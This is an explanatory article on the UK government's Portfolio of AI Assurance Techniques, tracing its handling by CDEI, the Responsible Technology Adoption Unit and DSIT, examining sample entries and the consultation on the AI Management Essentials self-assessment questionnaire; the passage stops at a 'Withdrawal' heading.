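# The UK Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques since 2024

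## What the Portfolio is and who has run it

The Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques is a searchable catalogue of case studies on GOV.UK, the British government's website. Each case study describes a way of checking whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation behind it, deserves trust. The government launched the catalogue on 7 June 2023, and it had 75 pages at a later count in GOV.UK's publishing documentation, *Document type*. The unit that built the Portfolio has since changed its name and then closed, and the department that published it closed in July 2026.

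### Assurance and the five principles

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government unit set up in 2018, created the Portfolio. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CDEI defined assurance as building confidence in AI "by measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets relevant criteria". The criteria may come from regulation, standards, ethical guidelines or an organisation's own values.

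A supermarket might buy software to rank job applications. An auditor could run a batch of old applications through it and measure how many men and how many women reach the shortlist. The software might pick 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women. The auditor then has to judge whether that gap is acceptable under equality law, or under the supermarket's own hiring policy, and report the answer to managers, applicants and perhaps a regulator. Specialists call this a bias audit. The verdict depends on the criterion as well as the numbers, since the same software could satisfy the law and still fall short of a stricter company policy.

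The supermarket could do this work itself, rely on the software's maker, or pay an outside firm. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published the Portfolio until July 2026, counted all three as assurance. In its 2025 *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, DSIT gave outside firms a particularly important role because they can verify a system independently and because the public cares as much about who checks a system as about how they check it.

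CDEI matched the techniques in the Portfolio to five principles from the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation. For the supermarket's software they would mean roughly this:

- Safety, security and robustness: the ranking stays reliable when an application looks unusual, and outsiders cannot tamper with it.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: applicants know that software ranks them, and the supermarket can explain how.
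- Fairness: the ranking does not discriminate unlawfully.
- Accountability and governance: someone at the supermarket answers for the results.
- Contestability and redress: a rejected applicant can challenge the decision and have a mistake put right.

These are all outcomes, and CDEI acknowledged in its launch post, *From principles to practice* (2023), that they leave open how to test whether a system achieves them. The white paper left existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields, rather than setting up an AI regulator to write such tests, and that approach survived the change of government in 2024. In January 2026, for example, ministers wrote about AI to 19 existing regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority, the medicines regulator and the schools inspectorate Ofsted. The template letter is in DSIT's *How will regulators enable safe AI powered innovation*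 (2026).

A company with an AI product therefore had a good deal of choice about how to show that it met the principles. CDEI's report *Industry Temperature Check* examined industry's views of assurance techniques and standards and how much it used them. Participants said that even when they wanted to assure their systems, they often did not know which techniques existed or how to apply them in their own setting. CDEI identified this lack of knowledge and skills as one of the key barriers and offered the Portfolio as a remedy.

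Nobody has to use the Portfolio. Readers can learn from it what others have tried, but not which methods the government considers good enough. CDEI stated at the launch that including a case study did not mean the government endorsed the technique or the organisation.

CDEI also had a commercial motive. It suggested that an AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £4 billion to the British economy. It based this figure on the success of the country's cyber security assurance industry, not on a measurement of firms that already sold AI assurance.

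The white paper had promised the catalogue for spring 2023. CDEI produced the first edition with techUK, the trade association for British technology companies. The edition contained fourteen case studies, according to Burges Salmon. CDEI then opened the Portfolio to submissions from organisations in every sector.

### From CDEI to the AI Opportunities Unit

CDEI had recently changed departments when the Portfolio appeared. Ian Murray, a DSIT minister, later told Parliament that the unit still belonged to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) at the end of the financial year in March 2023. Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025) republishes his answer. By 7 June CDEI was describing itself as part of DSIT, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had created earlier that year.

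CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) on 6 February 2024, the same day the government published its response to the white paper consultation. DSIT explained in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission". It described that mission as developing tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI in the private and public sectors, in support of the department's broader aim of innovation and economic growth.

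The change removed "ethics" from the unit's title and added "adoption". In a companion answer that Parallel Parliament carries under the same heading, Murray said that the unit's remit had stayed the same through the rebrand. He added that its functions had been evolving since 2018 in response to changes in data and AI.

The RTA was small, with about 32.9 full-time equivalent staff at the end of the 2023–24 financial year, less than two months after the renaming, according to Murray's figures. Besides maintaining the Portfolio, they worked on algorithmic transparency in the public sector, privacy-enhancing technologies (ways of using data without exposing the people in it), public attitudes to technology, and the Manchester Prize, a government competition for AI projects.

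The unit lasted less than a year under its new name. On 22 January 2025 it closed its blog with a final post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), which explained where its work and staff were going within DSIT. Its work on AI assurance in the wider economy moved to the new AI Opportunities Unit, along with the Manchester Prize. Its public sector work on responsible AI, algorithmic transparency and privacy moved to an enlarged Government Digital Service (GDS), which modernises the government's online services and had also absorbed a data ethics team from another office. The researchers on public attitudes moved to DSIT's Digital Inclusion team.

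DSIT justified the split by arguing that specialists in responsible technology would do more good working close to the people driving adoption. But it left no single team covering the whole subject. The people who advised companies on assurance and those who advised public bodies had worked together in a unit of about 33, and were now in different parts of the department.

The final post did not mention the Portfolio by name. Since the catalogue belongs to the economy-facing assurance work, it presumably passed to the AI Opportunities Unit. Eight days after the post, DSIT published a page about the catalogue, *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* (2025), that still credited the RTA and called it "a directorate within DSIT". In 2023, would-be contributors wrote to a CDEI mailbox. The accompanying guidance page, DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, now directs them to a departmental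 one.

On 10 October 2025 DSIT received several written parliamentary questions about what had happened to the unit. On 20 October, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Innovation* (2025), Murray repeated the January account almost word for word, saying that public sector work had gone to GDS, assurance to the AI Opportunities Unit, and public attitudes to Digital Inclusion. On 21 October, in the answer on staffing, he said that the RTA "was disbanded as a distinct directorate" and that other DSIT policy teams had taken on its functions.

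The two answers are not easy to reconcile where they mention GDS. On 20 October Murray said that one of the RTA's main strands had joined it. On 21 October, asked how many people in GDS did work equivalent to the RTA's, he replied that the RTA "does not sit within" GDS and that there was "no direct equivalence" between their functions.

Both answers can be literally true. A disbanded unit does not sit anywhere, and staff who merged with another data ethics team may no longer do work that can be counted separately. But someone who read only the second answer would conclude that nothing had gone to GDS. Murray also gave no staff numbers for equivalent work in GDS or the rest of DSIT. His answers therefore provide no later figure to compare with 32.9, and do not show whether the government put more or fewer people on AI assurance after the split.

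### The abolition of DSIT

Assurance was still prominent in the government's account of its AI policy in the spring of 2026. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, told MPs in May that the government was working in three ways to make sure that AI developed responsibly: through the AI Security Institute (the state body that studies the risks of advanced AI), the development of a wider AI assurance sector, and regulation at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2026).

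Two months later Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished DSIT. The notice that replaced the department's home page, the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, lists the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), DCMS and the Cabinet Office as its successors. The government justified the change to Parliament by saying that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belonged where they could have the most direct effect, according to the statement quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

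The UK government's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes*, assigns AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet is to drive the overall strategy, and GDS goes to DCMS. The fact sheet does not mention AI assurance for the wider economy. The Institute had a new home within days, but the assurance sector, which Narayan had put second to it in May, had no named one.

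The RTA's other two strands are easier to trace. The public sector work presumably moved to DCMS with the rest of GDS. Digital inclusion was to move there too, according to an internal document that DSIT confirmed to Computer Weekly.

Critics of the reorganisation had worried about such confusion. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, argued that one merit of DSIT had been its ability to consider AI alongside other new technologies and the government's digital strategy. She noted that the minister for AI now had responsibilities in two departments, neither of which housed GDS. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) judged AI policy the most fragmented area. But Ball also quotes Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the Institute for Government, who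 listed "perpetual restructuring" among DSIT's faults. The Portfolio's passage through two units and a break-up in under two years supports his criticism.

In August Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the three secretaries of state to clarify the changes (Civil Service World, *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*). They replied in a joint letter dated 8 September (UK Parliament, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). According to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026), the ministers confirmed that the Cabinet Office had overall AI strategy and that BIST kept some AI policy, including growth, innovation and infrastructure. They also admitted that a "small number of policy areas" still had no department (quoted in Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech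 policy in limbo*, 2026), and expected to settle the rest by the end of September. Neither report of the letter mentions AI assurance.

BIST is the most likely holder of the Portfolio. The assurance work had been in the AI Opportunities Unit since January 2025, alongside colleagues who promoted AI in the economy, and BIST is now responsible for AI growth. Tom Loosemore, a GDS co-founder whom Ball cites, also put AI adoption and preparedness with the business department. Burnham made Narayan minister for AI jointly in BIST and the Cabinet Office, and the UK government's profile of Narayan, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, lists "AI policy" among his BIST responsibilities.

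None of that is an official announcement. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads a government-backed consortium that aims to turn AI auditing into a recognised profession. The consortium launched in the same week as the changes, and BCS wrote in *All change in government departments for the tech sector* that it was still waiting to be told officially where the consortium would sit. The catalogue's entry in GOV.UK's publishing system, *AI assurance techniques*, lists DSIT as the responsible organisation, but it dates from May 2026, when DSIT still existed.

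## How the catalogue works and how it grew

### From submission to publication

Entries come from organisations that want to describe their own work. For the first edition, CDEI collected examples through an online questionnaire, techUK's *AI Assurance case studies*. Contributors named the organisation using the technique, chose a sector and a category from lists, and described the technique in up to 200 words. They also picked the most relevant of the principles that the government was proposing at the time, before it settled on five in the 2023 white paper. Three optional answers, of up to 200 words each, covered their motives, the main benefits and the main limitations. techUK did not ask what the technique had found, so a company could complete the whole form about an audit without stating whether the system had passed.

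techUK told contributors that CDEI would "sift and quality assure" their answers for relevance to AI assurance, trustworthiness and the government's proposed principles. CDEI might also ask them to expand on a case study. This was a check on whether a submission belonged in the catalogue, not on whether it was true. Neither body undertook to look at test results or speak to the people who used the system.

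Since the launch, contributors have submitted entries by email. DSIT's guidance includes no acceptance criteria and no mention of verification. The only caution for readers is a notice that inclusion is not an endorsement.

The link to the five principles is also weaker than it appears. CDEI and DSIT describe the mapping as their own work, but the questionnaire had already asked contributors to match their techniques to the proposed principles, and contributors explain the link in their own words in the published entries. A "Fairness" heading means that the contributor sees a connection with fairness, not that an official has judged the system fair.

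### Finding an entry

Readers can narrow the list with six filters:

- Use case has nine options, most of them kinds of technology, such as image recognition or deep learning, rather than uses.
- Sector has 18, which follow the official classification of British industries.
- Principle has the five from the white paper.
- Business function has ten, including human resources and customer services.
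- Technique has eleven.
- Approach has three: technical, procedural and educational.

The supermarket with the recruitment software would choose retail, human resources and bias audit.

DSIT defines eight techniques on its guidance page and shows in a table which of them suit each of seven stages in a system's life: scoping, data gathering and preparation, modelling and design, development, deployment, live operation, and retirement.

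| Technique | What the assessor does | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Forecasts effects on, for example, equality, human rights, data protection or the environment | Scoping to live operation |
| Impact evaluation | Examines such effects after the system has come into use | Live operation and retirement |
| Bias audit | Checks inputs and outputs for unfair bias | Development to live operation |
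| Compliance audit | Checks whether a company follows its own policies, regulations or the law | All seven |
| Certification | Attests, as an independent body, that a product, organisation or person has met objective standards | Data gathering to live operation |
| Conformity assessment | Checks before sale that a product meets the expectations specified or claimed for it | Modelling to live operation |
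| Performance testing | Measures the system against numerical requirements or benchmarks set in advance | Modelling to live operation |
| Formal verification | Uses mathematics to establish whether the system satisfies a requirement | Modelling to live operation |

A ninth column, for "other ongoing testing", covers every stage. The table is a rough guide to timing, but it does not always fit the definitions. For example, DSIT defines a bias audit as covering bias in the input data, yet does not recommend one at the data gathering stage, when skewed data would be easiest to fix. The categories also overlap, since conformity assessment can include both testing and certification.

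The technique filter adds three options to these eight: data assurance, risk assessment and assurance warranty. DSIT's guidance, borrowing from the Open Data Institute, a non-profit, describes data assurance as processes that increase confidence that data will meet a specific need and that the organisations handling it are trustworthy. It does not define the other two. Risk assessment is a familiar term, but a newcomer would have to guess that an assurance warranty is some kind of guarantee about how a system will perform.

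### From 14 entries to 75

The catalogue opened with fourteen entries. The first contributors included Nvidia, Shell, the auditor Babl AI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, according to Computer Weekly's *CDEI publishes portfolio of AI assurance techniques*. The Turing Institute had adapted a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields. Developers using the adapted method set out a structured argument for each claim they make about a system's ethical properties.

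In *Introducing CDEI's Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques*, CDEI official James Scott announced that it planned a second batch for September 2023. Burges Salmon later put the total at 72 in a note on the UK government's updated Portfolio. The firm described the RTA as the unit in charge, so its count dates from after CDEI took that name in February 2024 and probably from before the unit closed in January 2025.

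Submissions were still open in that period. In May 2024 Scott, by then at the RTA, used LOTI's *How to assure trustworthy AI in local government* to invite London councils to submit techniques they were working on. The audit firm Resaro's entry probably appeared that autumn, since a copy in the catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Resaro's Bias Audit* (2024), is dated 3 October. By the time of the latest count, other contributors included FairNow, which sells AI governance software and has at least three entries, and the firms NayaOne, CarefulAI and Advai.

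The latest count, from GOV.UK's *Document type* listing in November 2026, was 75. If the count of 72 dates from the RTA's lifetime, the catalogue gained 58 entries in its first twenty months or less and a net three in at least the next twenty-two. GOV.UK recorded an update to the search page in April 2026, but that could have been a change to its wording. DSIT never closed the Portfolio to submissions and still promises "future iterations with new case studies" in its guidance. But growth had almost stopped, and the slowdown roughly coincides with the break-up of the team that had run the catalogue.

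### Three entries

Resaro's entry concerns a tool that helps teachers in Singapore write testimonials for their students. A teacher enters a student's achievements and qualities, and a large language model drafts a testimonial that may support a university or scholarship application. Researchers had found that human referees tend to describe men and women differently, and the government agency behind the tool wanted to know whether the model did too.

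Resaro generated testimonials for students with similar qualities and achievements but different genders and races. It scored each text for emotional tone and formality, and sorted its adjectives into seven categories associated with gender stereotypes, such as assertiveness and concern for others. It then used regression to estimate how much gender or race shifted each score with the student's other attributes held constant.

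Resaro explains all this clearly, but the entry does not disclose the main result, which is whether the tool was biased. It also omits how many testimonials Resaro tested and which agency commissioned the work. It reports only secondary findings, that the model invented details in a small proportion of testimonials and sometimes got the local context wrong.

The missing information was already public in *Evaluating Fairness of LLM-Generated Testimonials*, an article by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The article identifies the tool as Appraiser and the sample as 3,520 testimonials. The testers gave each invented student one of eight names, chosen to suggest a man or a woman of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Eurasian background. They found no statistically significant difference by gender or race in tone, formality or choice of adjectives. A further test for combined effects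 of gender and race also found none.

GovTech concluded that Appraiser "does not produce biased testimonials". That is a little stronger than the evidence supports, because the test used only two names for each racial group, and finding no significant difference does not prove that none exists. Readers can weigh such points from GovTech's article but not from the Portfolio.

The two accounts also differ on the invented details. Resaro wrote that product design and guardrails had since addressed the problem. GovTech relied on teachers to catch invented details when they edited the drafts, and called the issue "an active area of research".

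The second entry, the Food Standards Agency's *Developing an AI-based Proof of Concept that prioritises businesses*, describes a machine learning tool that predicts food businesses' hygiene ratings. The agency built it so that local authorities could first inspect the businesses most likely to be breaking hygiene rules. Using the tool was voluntary, according to the official transparency record, the agency's *Food Hygiene Rating Scheme (FHRS)*.

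The agency carried out three assessments during development, covering responsible AI risks, effects on stakeholders, and privacy. It also tested the model for bias with Fairlearn, an open-source toolkit that shows how far predictions differ from the true values for different groups. Its measures included precision (the share of businesses flagged as risky that were risky) and recall (the share of risky businesses that the model flagged). Both matter because a model could be accurate overall and still miss more businesses with poor hygiene in one group than in another.

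The agency published none of the resulting figures in the entry. It reported that the assessments revealed unanticipated risks but did not identify them. It said the tool never went into live use, "owing to multiple reasons and competing priorities".

*Algorithm to suggest food inspections abandoned* (2024) is more informative, reporting that fifteen local authorities tried the tool for six weeks in 2022, in a trial that cost £100,000. Many authorities then found their own ways to clear the pandemic's inspection backlog, and the agency said automation raised too many ethical questions.

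Those questions would have been the most useful part of the entry. An organisation considering a similar tool could have learned what worried the agency and whether the three assessments had revealed it. If the assessments had, assurance would have helped to stop a doubtful project before it affected anyone. The agency instead listed greater user confidence in the system among the benefits. It acknowledged as limitations that some stakeholders were not ready for an AI tool and that they judged its accuracy differently.

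The third entry, the Institute for the Future of Work's *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, presents a method for employers who want to introduce software that affects hiring, pay, work allocation or discipline. It does not include an assessment of any system. The institute, a British research body, developed the method with a grant from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

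An employer first asks the supplier how the system works, or records its own design choices if it builds the software. It then gets a technical audit detailed enough for workers to scrutinise, and decides whether the likely effects justify a full assessment. If they do, it involves the workforce in identifying risks, documents how it will reduce them, and sets up monitoring. The institute also encourages firms to create a permanent forum where managers and workers' representatives can challenge the system after it goes live.

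This procedure is sensible and gives workers a larger role than a purely statistical audit would. But the institute doesn't name any employer that has followed it or report any system that changed as a result. It also acknowledges that it doesn't specify how to choose a good technical auditor, although the procedure depends on one. The OECD's listing for the tool, *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, invites interest in pilots and includes no use cases.

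### What readers can learn from the entries

The Portfolio does quite well at CDEI's stated aim of showing the range of options. The three entries above alone include a statistical audit by an outside firm, a set of internal assessments by a public body, and a procedure for consulting workers. A manager new to AI assurance would come away with several ideas.

The omissions matter more for CDEI's other aim, which was to help companies that did not know how to apply such techniques in their own setting. Someone choosing between methods needs to know what each one detected, what it missed and how much it cost. The government had reasons not to verify every claim, since the RTA was small and an official check might have looked like the endorsement the government wanted to avoid. But it could have asked contributors for their results without verifying or endorsing them.

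Many contributors were also selling something. In *NYC Bias Audits*, Holistic AI called its own platform "a complete solution" for auditing recruitment tools under a New York City law. The entry opens with a note that the example does not directly relate to the UK principles. Holistic AI, Deloitte, Mind Foundry and Nvidia were all members of techUK, which had helped CDEI develop the catalogue, as Kaye and Dixon (2023) pointed out in *Risky Analysis*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, an American research group. A trade association can properly ask its members for examples, but this is a poor way to find unflattering ones.

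Vendors sometimes acknowledge weaknesses. FairNow audits recruitment software with artificial job applications, and conceded in the OECD's *NYC Bias Audit With Synthetic Data* that these may lack the nuance of real ones. This concession describes a general limitation of the method rather than an audit that went wrong. Of the three entries examined here, only the Food Standards Agency's involves an abandoned project, and it gives little explanation.

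Computer Weekly raised a related concern at the launch. It cited a 2022 report by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, which warned of "audit-washing", in which companies offer false assurance by assessing themselves or hiring outsiders to assess them against the company's own goals. It also noted that the first edition had no example of adversarial auditing, in which outsiders examine a system that is otherwise closed to scrutiny. Because the catalogue depends on volunteers, it will tend to attract organisations that are willing to be examined.

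The techniques themselves may also be unsound. Kaye and Dixon reviewed 18 AI governance tools in depth, including guidance, questionnaires and software from governments and international bodies. They found that seven, or 38%, mentioned, recommended or used at least one of three measures that researchers had criticised. Two of these, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The third is the American four-fifths rule, under which a selection process looks suspect if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. The supermarket's software would fail this test, since 18 is only 60% of 30. Kaye and Dixon objected to using the rule outside the setting it was designed for.

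The 38% does not describe the Portfolio, which Kaye and Dixon covered in their wider survey but did not include in the 18 tools the figure is based on. The only British tool among the 18 came from the Information Commissioner's Office. They did find SHAP in at least one Portfolio entry, in which Nvidia used it to explain credit risk decisions. The figure is also broad, because a mention was enough for a tool to count. One of the seven tools counted came from Singapore's financial regulator, which had warned that SHAP and LIME could introduce bias.

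The OECD's Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI was another of the seven, and 15 of its entries featured the criticised measures. None of the 15 was a Portfolio case study, but DSIT refers readers to the OECD for tools and metrics, and the OECD republishes Portfolio entries, including those from Resaro and FairNow.

The OECD's stated rules are stricter. According to a statement that Kaye and Dixon quote, its staff vet submissions for accuracy and objectivity and remove any that go two years without an update. Under that rule, the Food Standards Agency's entry, still dated 6 June 2023, would be long overdue for an update. Yet the OECD's vetting still let in the 15 entries, which suggests that the Portfolio would need experts to review the methods as well as a check on the facts.

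There is little evidence that anyone has used the Portfolio to choose a technique. *Portfolio of AI assurances techniques* (James, 2024) lists it on a site for sharing digital resources, and the health technology outlet HTN reported on an entry about the software testing company Qualitest's work for NHS England. Scott recommended the Portfolio to London councils, but he worked for the unit that ran it. These sources show that people had heard of the catalogue, but none identifies an organisation that adopted a technique after finding it there.

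## The introductory guidance and the abandoned self-assessment tool

A catalogue of case studies is most useful to people who already know what kind of check they need. DSIT produced two other resources for organisations that did not yet know this. An online guide, published on 12 February 2024, explained the basic concepts of assurance. AI Management Essentials (AIME) was a questionnaire meant to let an organisation check its own management of AI. DSIT put a draft out for consultation in November 2024 and abandoned the tool in February 2026.

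In March 2024 the department also launched the Responsible AI Toolkit, a web page that gathered its resources. According to Slaughter and May's *This is not a drill*, the toolkit had three parts: material on assurance, guidance for public bodies on disclosing the algorithms they use, and the results of an annual survey of public attitudes to AI. The newest item on assurance was guidance for employers who use AI to analyse and filter CVs. The law firm hoped the toolkit would become the single place for government guidance on AI, but found it "quite light on content at present".

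### What the Introduction teaches

DSIT's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) treats the three verbs in the definition of assurance as three steps. Measuring means gathering data on a system's performance and effects. Evaluating means judging the risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in a standard or a regulator's guidelines. Communicating can mean an internal report, a dashboard, a public statement or, in the longer term, a certificate. For the supermarket's recruitment software, measuring would mean finding the shortlisting rates for men and women, and evaluating would mean judging those rates under equality law.

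DSIT then describes six mechanisms: risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification. The last five are also among the eight techniques it defines for the Portfolio. The catalogue includes risk assessment as a filter option without defining it, but the Introduction explains it as identifying what might go wrong with a system, including bias, loss of privacy, malicious use and damage to the organisation's reputation.

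The Introduction has no separate entries for certification or performance testing, which DSIT treats mainly as parts of conformity assessment. It omits impact evaluation altogether, although that is the only technique in the Portfolio's guidance that deals solely with systems already in use. Readers who move from the Introduction to the Portfolio therefore have to reconcile two different lists from the same department.

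The guide gives a large role to technical standards, which are agreed ways of doing things drawn up by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). DSIT writes that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". The reasoning is that a customer can't rely on an auditor's verdict if every auditor defines and measures bias differently.

DSIT illustrates this with a bias audit. One kind of standard helps to define "bias" and "fairness", another covers the company's internal processes, and a third supplies methods of measurement. A fourth should set how much bias is acceptable, which is the hardest question for the supermarket. But DSIT lists the same two documents for the fourth kind as for the third, which suggests it knew of no separate standard for acceptable levels of bias.

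Six short scenarios show how unnamed organisations use the mechanisms. For example, an online education platform holds staff workshops to identify the risks of personalised videos, and a bank hires consultants to verify a model that helps to assess mortgage applications. Three of the six scenarios end with the company having a "clearer" understanding.

The bias audit is more concrete. A growing company has built software to sift job candidates, and an outside auditor discovers that it favours people who live in a certain area. Since addresses can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, this may disadvantage some groups even if the software never sees those characteristics. Unlike Resaro's Portfolio entry, the scenario includes what the auditor found. The auditor then helps the developers correct the software. DSIT does not mention that this would make the auditor less independent in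 any later audit of the same system.

DSIT sends readers to the Portfolio for real examples just before these scenarios. It also mentions the catalogue in its account of the government's role and in the list of further resources. But the Portfolio does not feature in the five key actions that DSIT recommends at the end:

- Consider which existing laws apply, such as data protection law and the Equality Act 2010.
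- Train staff in AI assurance.
- Review internal governance, so that problems quickly reach someone who can deal with them.
- Look out for new guidance from regulators.
- Consider helping to write AI standards.

The five actions are sensible preparation, but none of them is to choose a technique and try it on a system, which is the step the Portfolio was meant to help with.

DSIT called its *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) a "living, breathing document" and promised to update it regularly, but in July 2026 the landing page still recorded only the original publication. The basic definitions have held up well enough, but the guide refers to the AI Safety Institute, which has since become the AI Security Institute, and invites questions to a mailbox at a department that no longer exists.

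### What AIME would have asked

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the AIME consultation at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, according to Scottish AI Alliance's *DSIT launches ‘Assuring the Future of AI’ report and public consultation*. The RTA also produced AIME. UKAuthority's *DSIT plans self assessment tool for AI deployments* reported that the tool was part of a package that included plans for an AI assurance platform.

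AIME was a questionnaire about a firm's "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which the firm controls its use of AI. It did not assess individual products, so a company could do well on it even if its chatbot worked poorly.

DSIT's consultation draft, *AI Management Essentials* (2024), names the three frameworks from which DSIT distilled the questions: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems; the risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, which is voluntary guidance; and the EU AI Act, which is a law. DSIT chose international frameworks partly so that work done for AIME would also count towards them, but completing AIME would not show compliance with any of the three.

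The draft has ten sections and 54 multiple-choice questions, counting sub-questions. Many of the questions apply only to firms that gave a particular answer to an earlier one.

| Theme | Section | A typical question, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | AI system record | Do you keep a record of the AI systems you develop and use? |
| | AI policy | Does your policy help people judge whether AI suits a given task? |
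| | Fairness | Do you have clear definitions of fairness for systems that directly affect individuals? |
| Managing risks | Impact assessment | Do you have a process for identifying effects on people's legal position or life opportunities? |
| | Risk assessment | Have you defined the conditions under which you would have to stop using a system? |
| | Data management | Do you document the origin of the data you use to develop AI? |
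| | Bias mitigation | Do you have records of all the data behind the AI systems you buy? |
| | Data protection | Do you record all personal data breaches? |
| | | |
| Communication | Issue reporting | Can employees, users and outsiders report concerns? |
| | Third party communication | Have you worked out what technical documentation interested parties need? |

The finished tool would have rated each section and generated recommendations from the answers. DSIT planned to present it as an interactive decision tree, loosely modelled on a readiness tool for Cyber Essentials, the government-backed cyber security certificate. It held back the ratings and recommendations until after the consultation, so respondents saw the questions without either.

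DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) describes AIME as voluntary, with a possible future role in public procurement. In its consultation questions, DSIT also asked for views on requiring everyone who supplies AI products or services to the government to complete the tool.

### A small firm with a chatbot

DSIT designed AIME mainly for start-ups and small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Suppose a furniture shop with ten staff pays a monthly fee for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about stock, delivery and refunds. The supplier built the chatbot on another company's large language model.

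The shop can record its one AI system in a spreadsheet (question 1.1). Question 1.4 is about whether it requests and receives documentation from suppliers. It could certainly email the supplier, but the draft gives little help with what to ask for.

The next section covers fairness. Chatbots count as systems with a direct impact on individuals, so the shop has to say whether it has a clear definition of fairness for its chatbot (3.2). It has never thought about this, so it answers no and, following the instructions, skips the remaining questions about detecting unfair outcomes and monitoring them over time. Throughout the draft, the least prepared firms see the fewest questions, though the missing recommendations might have made up for this.

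For question 4.1, the shop must say whether it has a process for identifying how its AI might affect people's life opportunities, their wellbeing, and society and the environment, "where appropriate". A chatbot that discusses sofas probably has little effect on anyone's life opportunities. But the only options are yes and no, so the shop answers no, as would a lender that has never considered which applicants its software rejects. The shop also has no obvious way to find out how much energy the chatbot uses.

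The shop does not train its own AI, so it can skip most of the data management section (6.1). It still has to answer question 7.1, on whether it acts against harmful bias related to the training data, although other companies chose that data. For question 7.2, it has to say whether it has records of "the full extent" of that data. It almost certainly has none and can't obtain any.

The shop's answer to question 7.2 means it skips question 7.3, on whether it has carried out due diligence on the training data. DSIT's note explains that due diligence may include asking the developer for the results of a bias audit. The shop could do that without seeing any training data, and it is probably the most useful thing a small buyer can do about bias. But the firms that need this suggestion don't see it, because the draft has them skip the question.

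The last section asks whether the shop has determined what technical documentation developers, users and researchers need. The supplier should answer that. The shop could simply tell customers that they are talking to a machine and how to reach a person.

The shop can answer some of the questions and would learn something from a few of them. But it cannot answer question 7.2 well, and 7.1 and the questions on technical documentation are really for someone else. Its rating would depend partly on how open its supplier had been.

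### The consultation

The consultation ran from 6 November 2024 to 29 January 2025 and drew 65 responses, 61 through an online survey and four by email. DSIT asked 16 questions and reported the answers to 11 of them in its formal response, *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026). This document describes opinion in phrases such as "the vast majority" and "some respondents" and gives no counts. DSIT's *AI Management Essentials tool* lists businesses of all sizes, trade associations, professional bodies, academics and legal services among the respondents, but DSIT did not publish how many were small firms.

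The vast majority of respondents considered AIME valuable and its structure sensible, and an overwhelming majority liked the idea of a decision tree. They asked most persistently for several routes through the questions, depending on a firm's size and whether it built or bought AI. They also asked for plainer language, templates and case studies. Respondents were divided on whether the tool would burden small firms.

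Two organisations said in published submissions that they did not find the tool overly burdensome. CIPL (2025), a think tank financed by a law firm and more than 85 member companies, praised the plain language but said few buyers could answer yes to question 7.2. It also wanted DSIT to tell firms that only use AI to ignore the final section. Responsible AI UK (2025), a network of researchers, said it could not judge the tool fully without the scoring system.

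*AI Management Essentials (AIME) Consultation* (2025), from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' body for England and Wales, is less favourable. It drew on small firms that had tried the tool. They felt that completing it properly in its current state would be "difficult and unrealistic", and were not convinced the benefits would justify the effort. ICAEW noted that most small firms use AI rather than build it, and suspected that DSIT's earlier engagement had biased the tool towards technology companies. That is plausible, since DSIT had reached small firms for its workshops through techUK, whose members are technology companies.

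ICAEW did not say how many firms took part, and it had an interest in the outcome, since it suggested that its members could advise businesses on the questionnaire. Even so, its evidence on burden should count for more, because it came from AIME's intended users. It also contains the best argument for keeping the tool, which is that a couple of the firms had never thought of having an AI policy until they saw AIME's question about one, and were now considering it.

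An overwhelming majority of respondents agreed that the proposed procurement requirement would encourage good practice, but most also thought it could harm competition because large suppliers would find the requirement easier to meet. Respondents also told DSIT that somebody would have to audit the answers. ICAEW noted that AIME required no evidence, so a business could answer "yes" to every question whether or not it was true.

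*BCS’ Response* (Penketh, 2025) collected the views of six BCS specialists. One, Alan Brown, warned that suppliers might give superficial answers unless procurement staff had the expertise to interpret them. Another, Steve Sands, supported the requirement and considered AIME much less onerous than making suppliers adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

These positions are compatible. A private questionnaire does not need an auditor, because false answers would mislead only the firm that gave them. Once a contract depends on the answers, firms have a reason to exaggerate, and checking the answers would add to the costs that already worried small suppliers.

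### Withdrawal

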